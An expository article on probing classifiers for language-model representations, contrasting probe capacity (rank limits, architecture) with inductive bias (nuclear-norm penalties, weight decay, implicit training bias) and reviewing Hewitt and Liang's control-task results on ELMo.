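# Capacity and Inductive Bias as Two Measures of Probe Complexity

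## Probes and the two meanings of a complex probe

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network to find out what information those vectors contain. Most probing work concerns language models and linguistic properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe predicts the property well on new sentences, researchers usually conclude that the network's vectors encode it. But a powerful enough classifier can learn to compute a property from almost any input, so this conclusion depends on the probe as well as the network. Researchers have therefore asked for simple probes, where "simple" can mean either that the probe can compute only a narrow range of functions (low capacity) or that its training favours some functions over others (inductive bias).

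Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Within a year, other groups had applied the idea to translation systems and image classifiers. Probing remains in regular use. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports probes for grammaticality on 25 language models and 67 datasets. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for Pythia-14m, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94.0% for the far larger Qwen3-14B.

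### Training and scoring a probe

A language model processes a sentence in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every word or piece of a word, and the next layer takes these vectors as input. The vectors are called hidden states, or representations. No one assigns a meaning to the individual numbers, so reading them directly reveals very little.

To train a probe, researchers run annotated sentences through the model and store the hidden state of each word at some layer next to the word's correct label. They then train a classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. The model itself stays frozen: training changes the probe's weights and nothing else. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the linear version its usual form,

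p(label | h) = softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row for each possible label, and b is a list of offsets. The product Wh gives every label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct labels. For a linear probe this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A multilayer probe inserts one or more further layers with a non-linear step between them, which lets it combine features in ways that no single matrix can. All the functions that a given architecture can compute, over every setting of its weights, make up its probe family.

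Researchers usually score a probe by its accuracy on words held out of training. Belinkov points out that this accuracy depends on the probe and the annotated data as well as on the model and the model's training data. An accuracy of 87.8% could be impressive or trivial, so researchers compare it with baselines, such as always guessing the most common label or probing a randomised version of the model. They then treat high accuracy as evidence that the property is present in the hidden states, or that it is "readable" or "extractable" from them, and low accuracy as evidence that it is missing or unusable. Belinkov observes that authors often use these terms without defining them.

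### The tasks and the word vectors

Part-of-speech labelling is one of two tasks that recur in the debate over probe complexity. The probe takes the vector of one word and predicts the word's grammatical category. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English sentences with hand-made grammatical annotation. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) used a coarser set of universal tags and covered Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish.

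The other task, dependency arc labelling, concerns pairs of words. A dependency analysis links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased a cat", both "dog" and "cat" depend on "chased", one as its subject and the other as its object. The probe receives the vectors of two linked words and must name the relation between them. (Hewitt and Liang's dependency edge prediction is a different task, in which the probe must find the word that a given word depends on.)

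Both labelling tasks are simplified versions of the older problems of tagging and parsing, in which a system works on the whole sentence. The probe is deliberately given only one or two vectors, so it can use the surrounding sentence only to the extent that those vectors already reflect it. The drawback is that the label can often be guessed from the words alone. Pimentel and colleagues built a lookup table that guesses the label each word, or pair of words, had most often in the training data. In English it reached 86% on part-of-speech labelling and 68% on arc labelling without a language model.

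For this reason researchers compare the hidden states of language models with much cruder word vectors. Five kinds matter most:

| Representation | Changes with the sentence? | Origin of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Yes | A recurrent language model that processes the sentence in both directions; it has two contextual layers |
| BERT | Yes | A transformer language model that learned to fill in missing words |
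| fastText | No | Training on a large body of text, with one vector per word built partly from its spelling |
| One-hot | No | The identity of the word, and nothing else |
| Random | No | One fixed draw of random numbers for each word |

The word "bank" has the same fastText vector in "river bank" and "bank loan", while BERT computes a different vector for each. If a contextual representation encodes more information about syntax than a fixed one, a good probing method should be able to show it.

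Strictly, a one-hot vector has a 1 in the position reserved for its word and 0 everywhere else. In their "one-hot" condition, Pimentel and colleagues instead gave each word a vector of random numbers and trained those vectors together with the probe, which amounts to feeding true one-hot vectors through a trainable first layer. In their random condition, the vectors began the same way but stayed fixed. The one-hot condition therefore has more trainable parameters than the others, which matters when comparing representations at supposedly equal probe complexity.

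### Why researchers wanted simple probes

Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Suppose that a model never maps two different sentences to the same hidden states. Then some function recovers the sentence x from its hidden states h, so any labelling of sentences, t(x), is also a function of h, computed by recovering the sentence and then labelling it. A probe family rich enough to contain this composite function can reach perfect accuracy on any task, given enough training data. It could do so even for properties that play no part in how the model organises its hidden states, and the accuracy would then reflect the sentences and the probe rather than that organisation.

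Alain and Bengio had made a related point using information theory. By the data processing inequality, a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer it was computed from. Yet when they attached linear probes to ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Since the amount of information cannot have grown, it must have become easier for a linear classifier to use. On this view, limiting the probe helps define what it measures, as well as guarding against giving the representation too much credit. A probe with no limit would not show this improvement.

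They also warned about overfitting. Large networks can fit random labels, and a probe that did so would yield meaningless measurements. They compared a probe to a thermometer, which registers a temperature without contributing to it. Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. The second comparison seems more accurate, since even a linear probe has trainable weights.

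Lee and Kondor (2026) repeat in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if a probe family is too rich, its success may mainly reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. One remedy is to prefer simple probes, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes this preference as disputed, because a more expressive probe can give a better estimate of how much information a representation holds about a property.

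### What a complexity measure measures

Arguments over whether a probe is too complex are hard to settle when people mean different things by "complex." Pimentel and colleagues proposed two distinctions for describing any measure of complexity.

A complexity measure can describe a whole model family or a single learned model. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a classical measure from learning theory, describes a family. It is the largest number of points to which the family can assign two labels in every possible combination. For straight lines dividing a plane, this number is three, whichever line training picks. The number of bits needed to store a trained classifier describes only that classifier, and another from the same family might need many more.

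The other distinction is between two aspects of complexity, capacity and bias. Capacity concerns which functions an architecture can compute with some setting of its weights, and bias concerns which of those functions training is likely to reach. Pimentel and colleagues call these the hard and the soft constraints on a model. Among their own methods, a cap on the rank of a probe's weight matrix lowers its capacity, whereas a penalty on the matrix's nuclear norm, one measure of its size, imposes a bias without changing the capacity. They class tests that use random labels, including Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, as estimates of capacity.

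That last classification is not entirely clear-cut. *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, distinguishes representational capacity, which covers every function in the family, from effective capacity, which also reflects the limits of the training algorithm. When a trained probe fails to memorise random labels, the test cannot fully separate an inability to represent them from a failure of training to find the right weights.

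Pimentel and colleagues also claim that the choice of measure affects how much linguistic structure researchers attribute to hidden states. Suppose, for example, that two representations each mark nouns and verbs along a single direction. In representation A, nouns lie at +1 and verbs at −1, while in representation B they lie at +0.01 and −0.01. A linear probe can separate the words perfectly in both, so the two score the same on a measure of capacity. But to make equally confident predictions from B, the probe needs weights 100 times as large, which makes a penalty on squared weights 10,000 times as large. Under a strong penalty the probe will do worse on B, and a researcher could report that B encodes the distinction less well. That conclusion is justified only if the scale of a hidden state should count, and is otherwise an artefact of the penalty.

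### The same curves, differently chosen

Fitting a curve to points shows the difference between capacity and bias without any linguistics. A polynomial of degree 9,

f(x) = α₀ + α₁x + α₂x² + … + α₉x⁹,

has ten coefficients, and can therefore pass exactly through any ten points with different values of x. Fleuret, in *Over and under fitting*, a set of lecture notes on deep learning, fits such polynomials to noisy samples from a curve that is flat on its left half and quadratic on its right. With no penalty, the degree-9 fit goes through every training point and swings away from the true curve in between. Fleuret then keeps the degree at 9 and changes what training minimises to

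(sum of squared errors) + ρ × (α₀² + α₁² + … + α₉²).

When ρ is large, training selects smooth curves with small coefficients, and the curves stay similar from one noisy sample to the next. As ρ shrinks towards zero, the swings return. Changing ρ affects which curve training selects but not the capacity. The ten coefficients can still take any value, so every curve available without the penalty remains available, including the one that passes through all ten points.

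Fleuret's other remedy, lowering the degree, does change the capacity, because a cubic cannot fit ten arbitrary points however long it is trained. In his example, the error on new data was lowest at degree 3. A degree limit can also be written as a penalty that is zero for the permitted coefficients and infinite for any non-zero coefficient beyond them, so a hard constraint is the extreme case of a soft one. For this reason, *Machine Learning Basics* treats preferences as a general way of controlling capacity, using "capacity" more broadly than Pimentel and colleagues do.

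The distinction still matters in practice as long as the penalty is finite. The sum of squared errors grows with the number of data points, while a penalty of fixed strength does not, so enough data will override the preference. But a model restricted to cubics cannot become a polynomial of degree 9, however much data it is given. Likewise, when a probe's training loss is a sum over words, a larger annotated corpus weakens the effect of a fixed weight penalty but not that of a limit on the architecture.

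### Restriction biases and soft biases

Machine learning has general terms for this contrast. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) distinguishes restriction biases, which remove functions from consideration, from soft biases, which keep every function available but prefer some to others. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, has a restriction bias because it must apply the same weights at every position in the image. One could create a soft version by penalising an unrestricted network for using different weights at different positions.

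Wilson argues for soft biases. In one experiment he fitted three kinds of polynomial on three problems with varying amounts of data: order 2, order 15, and order 15 with a penalty that rises with the power of x. The penalised polynomials did at least as well as the others in every case, and used the higher powers only when they were needed to fit the data. But his goal is accurate prediction on new data, whereas a probing researcher wants to learn about the representation. A flexible probe with a mild preference for simple rules may predict very well because, given enough labels, it has learned a complicated rule. His advice on building predictors therefore does not directly apply to building probes.

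Wilson also uses different terminology from Pimentel and colleagues, calling both hard and soft constraints "inductive bias". From here on, "bias" means only soft constraints, and "capacity" covers hard ones. Neither sense of "bias" refers to social bias or to the offset b in a linear probe, which is also called a bias in machine learning.

Wilson argues that capacity and bias often do not trade off, so a family can represent more functions without having weaker preferences among them. He cites evidence that larger neural networks can take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, because training a larger network tends to produce more compressible solutions. A family can thus have more capacity while the model that training selects from it is simpler. Wilson's evidence comes from networks much larger than a typical probe, and the effect may be weaker or absent in networks as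 small as probes. Still, a researcher cannot infer the strength of a probe's bias from the size of its family.

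## What rank limits, weight penalties and training do to a linear probe

In a linear probe, a single matrix holds everything that training learns, so the effects of capacity and bias are easy to calculate. For k labels and hidden states of d numbers, a linear probe without offsets computes

p(t | h) = softmax(Wh),

where t is a label and W has k rows and d columns. The two methods of Pimentel and colleagues, the rank cap and the nuclear-norm penalty, both act on W.

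### Limiting the rank

Any matrix W is a sum of simple parts, known as its singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the space of hidden states, each u is a pattern of scores over the k labels, and each singular value σ is a strength of zero or more. The v's all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and so do the u's. To score a word, the probe takes each v in turn, computes how far h extends along it, multiplies the result by the matching σ, and adds that multiple of the matching u to the scores. The rank of W is the number of non-zero singular values, which is the number of v's that affect the scores.

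Pimentel and colleagues cap the rank at r by splitting W into a product of two smaller matrices, W = AB. The r × d matrix B turns the hidden state into r numbers, and the k × r matrix A turns those numbers into k scores. The product AB cannot have a rank above r, whatever values training gives A and B.

The two factors hold r(k + d) numbers between them, but r² of these are redundant. For any invertible r-by-r matrix C, replacing A with AC and B with C⁻¹B leaves the product unchanged. The number of free parameters is therefore

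r(k + d − r).

For the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, this gives 46,080 parameters at full rank, 10,590 at rank 10 and 1,068 at rank 1. (A cap of 44 excludes nothing. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting the average row from every row of W leaves the probabilities unchanged and brings the rank down to 44 or less.)

A low cap on rank rules out many ways of assigning labels. At rank 1, every word gets the same pattern of scores, u₁, multiplied by a number that depends on the word. If the number is positive, the probe predicts the tag with the largest entry in u₁, and if it is negative, the tag with the smallest. The probe can therefore predict only two of the 45 tags, however long it is trained. At rank 2, the probe places each word at a point in a plane. Each tag can now have its own wedge of the plane where the probe predicts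 it, but each wedge borders only two others.

These examples assume a probe without offsets. If the probe adds a separate offset to each score, it can predict all 45 tags even at rank 1, with each tag scoring highest on a different segment of a line. Pimentel and colleagues mention that offsets can also be included by appending a 1 to every hidden state and giving W an extra column. The rank limit then applies to the offsets too, and a rank-1 probe can again predict only two tags. So two probes with the same nominal rank can differ considerably in capacity.

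A rank cap also makes training harder. As Neyshabur (2017) explains in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, limiting the inner dimension of a matrix product is the same as constraining its rank, and the resulting problem is intractable for most losses and has many local minima. An ordinary linear probe avoids this difficulty because its training problem is convex. A rank-5 probe may do badly either because no rank-5 matrix does well or because training failed to find one that does.

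### Penalising the nuclear norm

The nuclear norm of W, written ‖W‖\*, is the sum of its singular values. To apply the penalty, Pimentel and colleagues left the rank alone and trained the probe to minimise

−∑ log p(tᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖\*,

where the sum runs over the words in the training data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each combination of language, task and representation they trained 50 probes this way, with values of λ from about 0.001 to 8 as well as zero, and another 50 with rank caps. They did not expect the penalty to improve accuracy, since a linear probe with few inputs and a large training set is more likely to underfit than to overfit. They used it to vary complexity. The nuclear norm is the closest convex substitute for the rank, so the training problem stays convex.

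The effect is easiest to see in a simplified problem. Replace the logarithmic loss with half the squared error, averaged over the training examples, and suppose that the hidden states are whitened, meaning that their d numbers are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. The loss then equals

½‖W − M‖² + a constant,

where M is the best matrix without any restriction and ‖W − M‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W and M. Suppose that M has singular values 5, 2 and 0.5.

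With a rank limit of 2, the best matrix keeps the two largest singular values and drops the third, leaving 5, 2 and 0. With a nuclear-norm penalty, the problem splits into a separate one for each singular value σ of M, which is to find the s ≥ 0 that minimises

½(s − σ)² + λs.

The solution is s = σ − λ, or zero if σ is smaller than λ. With λ = 1, σ values of 5, 2 and 0.5 shrink to 4, 1 and 0. Weight decay, which penalises the squared entries of W, replaces λs with ½λs², so the solution becomes s = σ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the same values shrink to 2.5, 1 and 0.25.

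The rank limit leaves the directions it keeps unchanged. The nuclear-norm penalty weakens every direction by the same amount and eliminates the weakest. Weight decay shrinks all directions by the same proportion and eliminates none, so it does not by itself favour a low rank.

### Adding more data

Pimentel and colleagues' loss is a sum over words, so a fixed penalty has less effect as the corpus grows, just as it did for the polynomials. In the simplified problem, when the loss is summed over n examples, the nuclear-norm penalty subtracts λ/n from each singular value instead of λ. The table gives the singular values for λ = 1,000, assuming that more data would not change M. It also covers a hard limit on the nuclear norm and a penalty on the rank, which adds λ to the loss for every non-zero singular value.

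| Restriction | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 2, 0.5 | 5, 2, 0.5 |
| Rank at most 2 | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 2, 0 |
| Penalty on the rank | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 2, 0.5 |
| Nuclear norm at most 5 | 4, 1, 0 | 4, 1, 0 |
| Penalty on the nuclear norm | 4, 1, 0 | 4.9, 1.9, 0.4 |
| Weight decay | 2.5, 1, 0.25 | 4.55, 1.82, 0.45 |

With 1,000 examples, limiting a quantity gives the same results as penalizing it. With 10,000, the probe uses the third direction again under both penalties but still cannot use it under either limit.

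The table also shows that Pimentel and colleagues' two methods differ in both what they restrict and how they restrict it. One limits the number of directions, and the other penalizes their total strength. If the two methods ranked a pair of representations differently, either difference could be responsible. A rank penalty or a hard limit on the norm would help to separate the effects of the two differences.

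Real probes use the logarithmic loss and hidden states with correlated entries, so the penalty does not subtract exactly λ/n from each singular value, but a similar threshold applies. A singular value stays at zero if raising it slightly would reduce the summed loss by less than λ per unit of increase. That reduction tends to grow with the size of the corpus, so the same λ imposes a weaker preference in a language with a large annotated corpus than in one with a small corpus.

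### Does a norm limit restrict capacity?

One argument for classing the nuclear-norm penalty as an inductive bias is that even a hard limit on the norm excludes no linear rule for assigning labels. Multiplying W by a positive number scales every score by the same factor, so the highest-scoring label stays the same and any rule can be written with as small a norm as one likes. A rank limit of 1, by contrast, excludes every rule that uses more than two labels.

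A norm limit restricts the probe's confidence. Suppose the probe chooses between two labels and scores the correct one 4 points higher for some word. Softmax then gives the correct label a probability of 98.2%. Halving the weights reduces the lead to 2 points and the probability to 88.1%. Shrinking them to a tenth of their original size reduces the probability to 59.9%. The predicted label stays the same, but the loss increases.

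By making a probe less confident, a weight penalty can also change which rule training selects. A more accurate rule may need large weights because it depends on a direction along which examples with different labels lie close together, and training may not select it for that reason. The penalty can therefore lower a probe's accuracy even though the probe can still represent the better rule.

When functions output probabilities and not just labels, a hard norm limit reduces capacity because it excludes functions that output probabilities near 0 or 1. Neyshabur defines the capacity of a class of models as the number of examples needed for training error to come close to the error on new data. This is roughly the largest number of randomly labeled examples that the class can fit. For models that output scores, he counts an example as fitted only if the score has the right sign and its magnitude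 exceeds a chosen margin.

Suppose a linear probe predicts one of two labels when w·h is positive and the other when it is negative. If hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, the probe can fit up to 1,024 points with arbitrary labels. If w also has length at most B, hidden states have length at most R, and every score must clear a margin γ, then by a standard result the number of points is at most (BR/γ)², whatever the dimension. With B = 1, R = 10 and γ = 1, the probe can fit at most 100 points. Halving B lowers the maximum to 25. Without the margin, limiting the length of w does not change how many points the probe can fit.

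The relation between penalties and limits also complicates the classification. Let L(W) be any loss, and suppose that Ŵ minimises L(W) + λ‖W‖\*. Call its nuclear norm τ. For any other matrix W,

L(W) + λ‖W‖\* ≥ L(Ŵ) + λτ.

Every W with a nuclear norm of at most τ has L(W) ≥ L(Ŵ), so Ŵ also solves the problem with a hard limit of τ and no penalty. This is why the table gives 4, 1 and 0 both for a penalty and for a limit of 5. With a convex loss such as the probe's, the converse normally holds too, so for every hard norm limit there is a penalty that gives the same solution.

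A researcher who sees only one trained probe therefore cannot tell whether a penalty or a norm limit produced it. But a given penalty matches a given limit only for a particular dataset. In the example, a penalty of 1,000 corresponds to a limit of 5 with 1,000 examples and 7.2 with 10,000. Whether a restriction is hard or soft thus depends on how the solution would change with different data.

### A dispute over soft and hard constraints

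*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, recently prompted linguists to debate whether the contrast between soft and hard constraints makes sense. The article argues that language models can inform the study of human language. It holds that learning in large neural networks depends less on a fixed set of permitted grammars than on many soft constraints, only some of which are specific to language.

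In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to a sharply critical commentary by Heinz and Rawski, *You can't be neutral on a moving train*. They report its objection that every learner is under a hard constraint, because it can consider only hypotheses from some fixed class of computable functions. They answer that this makes the term "hard constraint" trivial, since no possible learner could escape such a constraint. They find large networks interesting because the limits of the hypothesis space matter less than the preferences within it, and they cite Wilson (2025) for the theory behind this.

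Another commentary, by Wilcox and Newport, supports Futrell and Mahowald with an example from animal behaviour. Ducklings become attached to moving objects that they follow soon after hatching. They attach more strongly to a real duck or a sphere than to other shapes, and the tendency to become attached declines gradually with age. In nature, these graded preferences reliably lead ducklings to attach to ducks, though they can also attach to a sphere. Strong preferences can therefore look like a hard limit in a normal environment, and only an unusual environment shows the difference.

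Futrell and Mahowald's reply seems right about large networks, but it applies less well to probes. Their argument depends on the hard limits being too wide to affect what the network learns. A linear probe with 46,080 weights cannot fit arbitrary labels for the roughly one million words of the Penn Treebank, so its hard limit does affect the result, and a rank limit of 10 affects it even more.

### Weight decay on one matrix or on two

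A probe's bias can change while its capacity stays the same. Suppose a researcher writes W as a product AB, as in the rank-limited probe, but sets the inner dimension to 45, the number of tags. W cannot have a rank above 45 anyway, so AB can equal any matrix that W could. The probe family is therefore the same, even though the factors contain 48,105 numbers instead of 46,080.

Now add weight decay. Applied to W, it penalises the sum of the squared singular values. Applied to the factors, it penalises the squared entries of A and B. Neyshabur gives the identity that describes the result:

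‖W‖\* = the minimum of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) over all A and B with AB = W.

The case of a single number w = ab, with penalty ½(a² + b²), shows why. If w = 4, choosing a = 4 and b = 1 gives a penalty of ½(16 + 1) = 8.5, while a = b = 2 gives ½(4 + 4) = 4. Factors of equal magnitude give the smallest penalty, which is |w| rather than w². For matrices, the same reasoning applies to each singular value.

Weight decay on two factors therefore amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. In the earlier example, weight decay of strength 1 on W left singular values of 2.5, 1 and 0.25, while the same weight decay on the factors A and B leaves 4, 1 and 0. Both probes are linear with weight decay of 1 and can represent the same functions, but only the factored one favours low rank.

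Neyshabur points out that a low nuclear norm allows many factors as long as their total influence is limited, whereas a low rank allows only a few factors, of any strength. If a hidden state encodes a grammatical property weakly along many directions, a rank limit may exclude most of them, while a mild nuclear-norm penalty could keep them all.

The preprint of *Pareto Probing* confuses weight decay on W with a nuclear-norm penalty. Pimentel and colleagues relate their penalty to a prior, a probability distribution expressing which matrices are plausible before training. Their equation 5 defines a prior proportional to exp(−½λ‖W‖\*²), and they equate it with a normal distribution over matrices by treating ‖W‖\*² as equal to tr(WᵀW). But tr(WᵀW) is the sum of the squared singular values, or squared Frobenius norm, which is what weight decay penalizes, whereas ‖W‖\*² is the square of their sum.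 For the 2-by-2 identity matrix, both singular values are 1, so the squared nuclear norm is 4 and the trace is 2. The two are equal only for matrices of rank 1 or 0.

A normal prior of the kind they describe corresponds to ordinary weight decay on W. The prior that matches their training objective is proportional to exp(−λ‖W‖\*), without the square, and is not normal. The mistake does not affect their nuclear-norm experiments, because they define the objective separately and correctly, but it does affect the connection they draw between the nuclear norm and Bayesian measures of complexity. Such a measure, if computed with the normal prior, would penalize large weights rather than high rank.

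### What training prefers without a penalty

Even without a penalty, the training method can favour some solutions over others. Researchers call this implicit bias or implicit regularisation and have studied it mostly in matrix recovery, the task of reconstructing a matrix from a few measurements. Many matrices fit the measurements perfectly, so the training method determines which one results.

*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in recovering a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 weighted sums of its entries. The researchers wrote the unknown matrix as X = UUᵀ, with U also 50 by 50, so the factorisation imposed no rank limit. They then adjusted U by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. When U started close to zero, this recovered the target well.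 Gradient descent on X itself could reach the same matrices and also fitted the measurements perfectly, but it reconstructed the target much less accurately.

The solutions differ because X grows differently in each case. When gradient descent adjusts the entries of X directly, each step adds a combination of the measurement matrices. Starting from zero, it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. When it adjusts U, the change in X at each step is proportional to X itself, as interest is to a bank balance. The directions most strongly supported by the data soon outgrow the rest, which may still be close to zero when the error vanishes.

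Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that the factorised method finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm if its steps are small enough and it starts close enough to zero. They proved this for the case in which the measurement matrices commute, meaning that multiplying any two gives the same result in either order.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested the conjecture by recovering 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from a sample of their entries. It used products of two, three or four full-sized matrices, so each product could represent any 100-by-100 matrix. With many observed entries, the solutions approached the smallest nuclear norm. With few, they had a larger nuclear norm than necessary but a lower effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry most of the matrix's strength. Products of three or four matrices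 tended more strongly toward low rank than products of two, and recovered the target more accurately.

Arora and colleagues also worked out how fast each singular value grows. For a product of N matrices that starts near zero, the speed is proportional to

σ^(2 − 2/N),

multiplied by how strongly the data pull in that direction. With a single matrix, the exponent is 0 and the current size of a singular value makes no difference. With two matrices the exponent is 1, so under an equal pull a singular value of 1 grows 100 times as fast as one of 0.01. With three it grows about 460 times as fast, and with four 1,000 times. Each added matrix widens the gap between strong and weak directions without adding a single function to the family.

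These results led Arora and colleagues to doubt that any norm could describe the bias. Later work supports their doubt. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that other researchers have formally refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture, and suggests thinking of the bias as a rough way to minimise rank. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (Hou, Sra and Yurtsever, 2025) describes a counterexample by Razin and Cohen in which every norm of the solution grows without limit while its rank falls towards the minimum.

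Hou and colleagues also found that the usual factorisation yields only approximately low-rank matrices. When they recovered a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 3 from 900 entries, the solution had small but non-zero singular values beyond the third. They then placed a diagonal matrix between the two factors and limited the size of the factors. The new model could represent every matrix the old one could, but it found solutions of rank exactly 3. Measuring the rank of a probe trained without a rank limit therefore requires a cut-off below which singular values count as zero. Without one, the probe may have full rank even when almost all of its predictions depend on a few directions.

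### How far these results apply to probes

None of these experiments trained a probe. In matrix recovery, many solutions have zero error, and implicit bias determines which one training reaches. A probing dataset, by contrast, usually contains far more words than the hidden state has dimensions, and the hidden states of words with different labels overlap. In that case an ordinary linear probe has a single best solution, apart from shifts in W that leave the softmax output unchanged. Training to convergence reaches it from any starting point, so implicit bias can affect the result only if training stops early. A two-factor probe with no rank limit and no penalty has the same best solution.

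When the dataset is so small, or the property so clearly encoded, that some linear probe labels every training example correctly, several different rules may fit perfectly. Vardi explains that, with two labels and the logarithmic loss, gradient descent makes the direction of the weights converge to the rule with the largest margin, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups of examples. Splitting the probe into several linear layers does not change this direction, provided that training drives the loss to zero. With two labels, only one direction matters, the difference between the two rows of W, so there is no lower rank for the extra layers to favour.

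But once every example is on the correct side, larger weights always reduce the loss further, so the norm of the weights grows for as long as training continues. The direction converges very slowly, with its distance from the largest-margin rule shrinking in proportion to 1/log T after T steps. Halving that distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. For an unpenalised probe on such data, the nuclear norm depends on when the researcher stopped training, so two representations could get different complexity scores simply because one probe trained for longer.

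## The case for limiting the probe so that it cannot memorise

Rank and norm describe a probe's weights, but Hewitt and Liang proposed judging a probe by what it can learn. On their view, a good probe does well on the linguistic task and badly on random labels, which have nothing to do with grammar. With enough data, an expressive probe can learn even random labels from hidden states that preserve the whole sentence, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about the language model. If a probe fails on random labels, its success on parts of speech probably depends partly on how the model organises its hidden states.

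Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019) compares the probed model to a camera. Nobody would say that a camera has learned to recognise objects because a neural network can classify its photographs. The post also gives a toy example, roughly as follows. A language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a model marks every word as either M or N. Words marked M are always Q, while words marked N may be R or S. A probe that receives only these marks must confuse R with S, and its errors correctly show that the model does not distinguish them. But real hidden states also contain traces of the word itself. A probe that can recover the word can learn from the annotated data that one word is R and another is S. The errors then disappear, although the model has not changed.

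This version of the argument assumes less than the one about lossless hidden states. The probe only has to recognise words and memorise a label for each, and does not have to reconstruct the sentence or be trained on unlimited data.

### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang's test for this ability, the control task, relies on the difference between a word type, such as "dog", and a word token, which is one occurrence of "dog" in a text. For part-of-speech labelling, the steps are:

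1. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for every word type in the corpus. Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to their real frequency, so common tags stayed common.
2. Give every token the tag of its type, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same hidden states with these labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

If the draw gives "dog" the tag for prepositions, every "dog" in the corpus counts as a preposition. Knowing this does not help the probe with "cat", or even with "dogs". The score that results from the comparison is

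selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task.

The labels are drawn at random, independently of the language model's training, so the model cannot have learned them. Fixing one label per word type is just as important, because the probe can then reuse a memorised label in new sentences. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of held-out tokens whose types also occur in the probe's training data, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest. If every token had its own random label, no probe could beat guessing on new text, and only its accuracy on the training data would be informative.

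Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found this effect when probing for statistics such as the frequency of words and short word sequences. Their training and test sets had no sequences in common, so the control probes did worse than always guessing the average. Selectivity was therefore higher than the score on the real task.

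For dependency edge prediction, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: it depends on itself, on the first word of the sentence, or on the last. The probe has to remember which of three options applies to each word type, rather than which of 45, but it must also locate the ends of the sentence. Control accuracies on the two tasks are therefore not comparable.

### Results on ELMo

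Hewitt and Liang tested linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo's first contextual layer. For dependency edges they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their two vectors through a matrix. Each cell of the table gives linguistic accuracy / control accuracy, with selectivity in brackets. Dropout here switches off a random 40% of the probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step.

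| Probe | Default | With dropout | Chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech: linear | 97.2 / 71.2 (26.0) | 97.1 / 67.3 (29.8) | 97.0 / 64.0 (33.0) |
| Parts of speech: one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 (4.5) | 97.5 / 93.4 (4.1) | 97.2 / 80.6 (16.6) |
| Parts of speech: two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 (4.2) | 97.4 / 94.1 (3.4) | 97.2 / 81.7 (15.4) |
| Dependency edges: bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 (6.6) | 90.4 / 73.7 (16.7) | 91.0 / 83.1 (7.9) |
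| Dependency edges: one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 (−0.7) | 93.8 / 93.1 (0.7) | 90.5 / 84.3 (6.2) |
| Dependency edges: two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 (1.9) | 94.7 / 93.5 (1.3) | 92.8 / 89.8 (3.0) |

The chosen part-of-speech probes all had a rank or hidden size of 10. For dependency edges, the choices were weight decay of 0.01 for the bilinear probe, weight decay of 0.1 for the network with one hidden layer, and a hidden size of 50 for the network with two. (The article's prose credits the unregularised bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to the probe with dropout.)

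On part-of-speech tagging, replacing the linear probe with a one-hidden-layer network raised linguistic accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6 points, so the extra capacity helped almost entirely with memorising. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered linguistic accuracy by only 0.1 points but control accuracy by 12.2 points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with the usual settings have far more capacity than they need.

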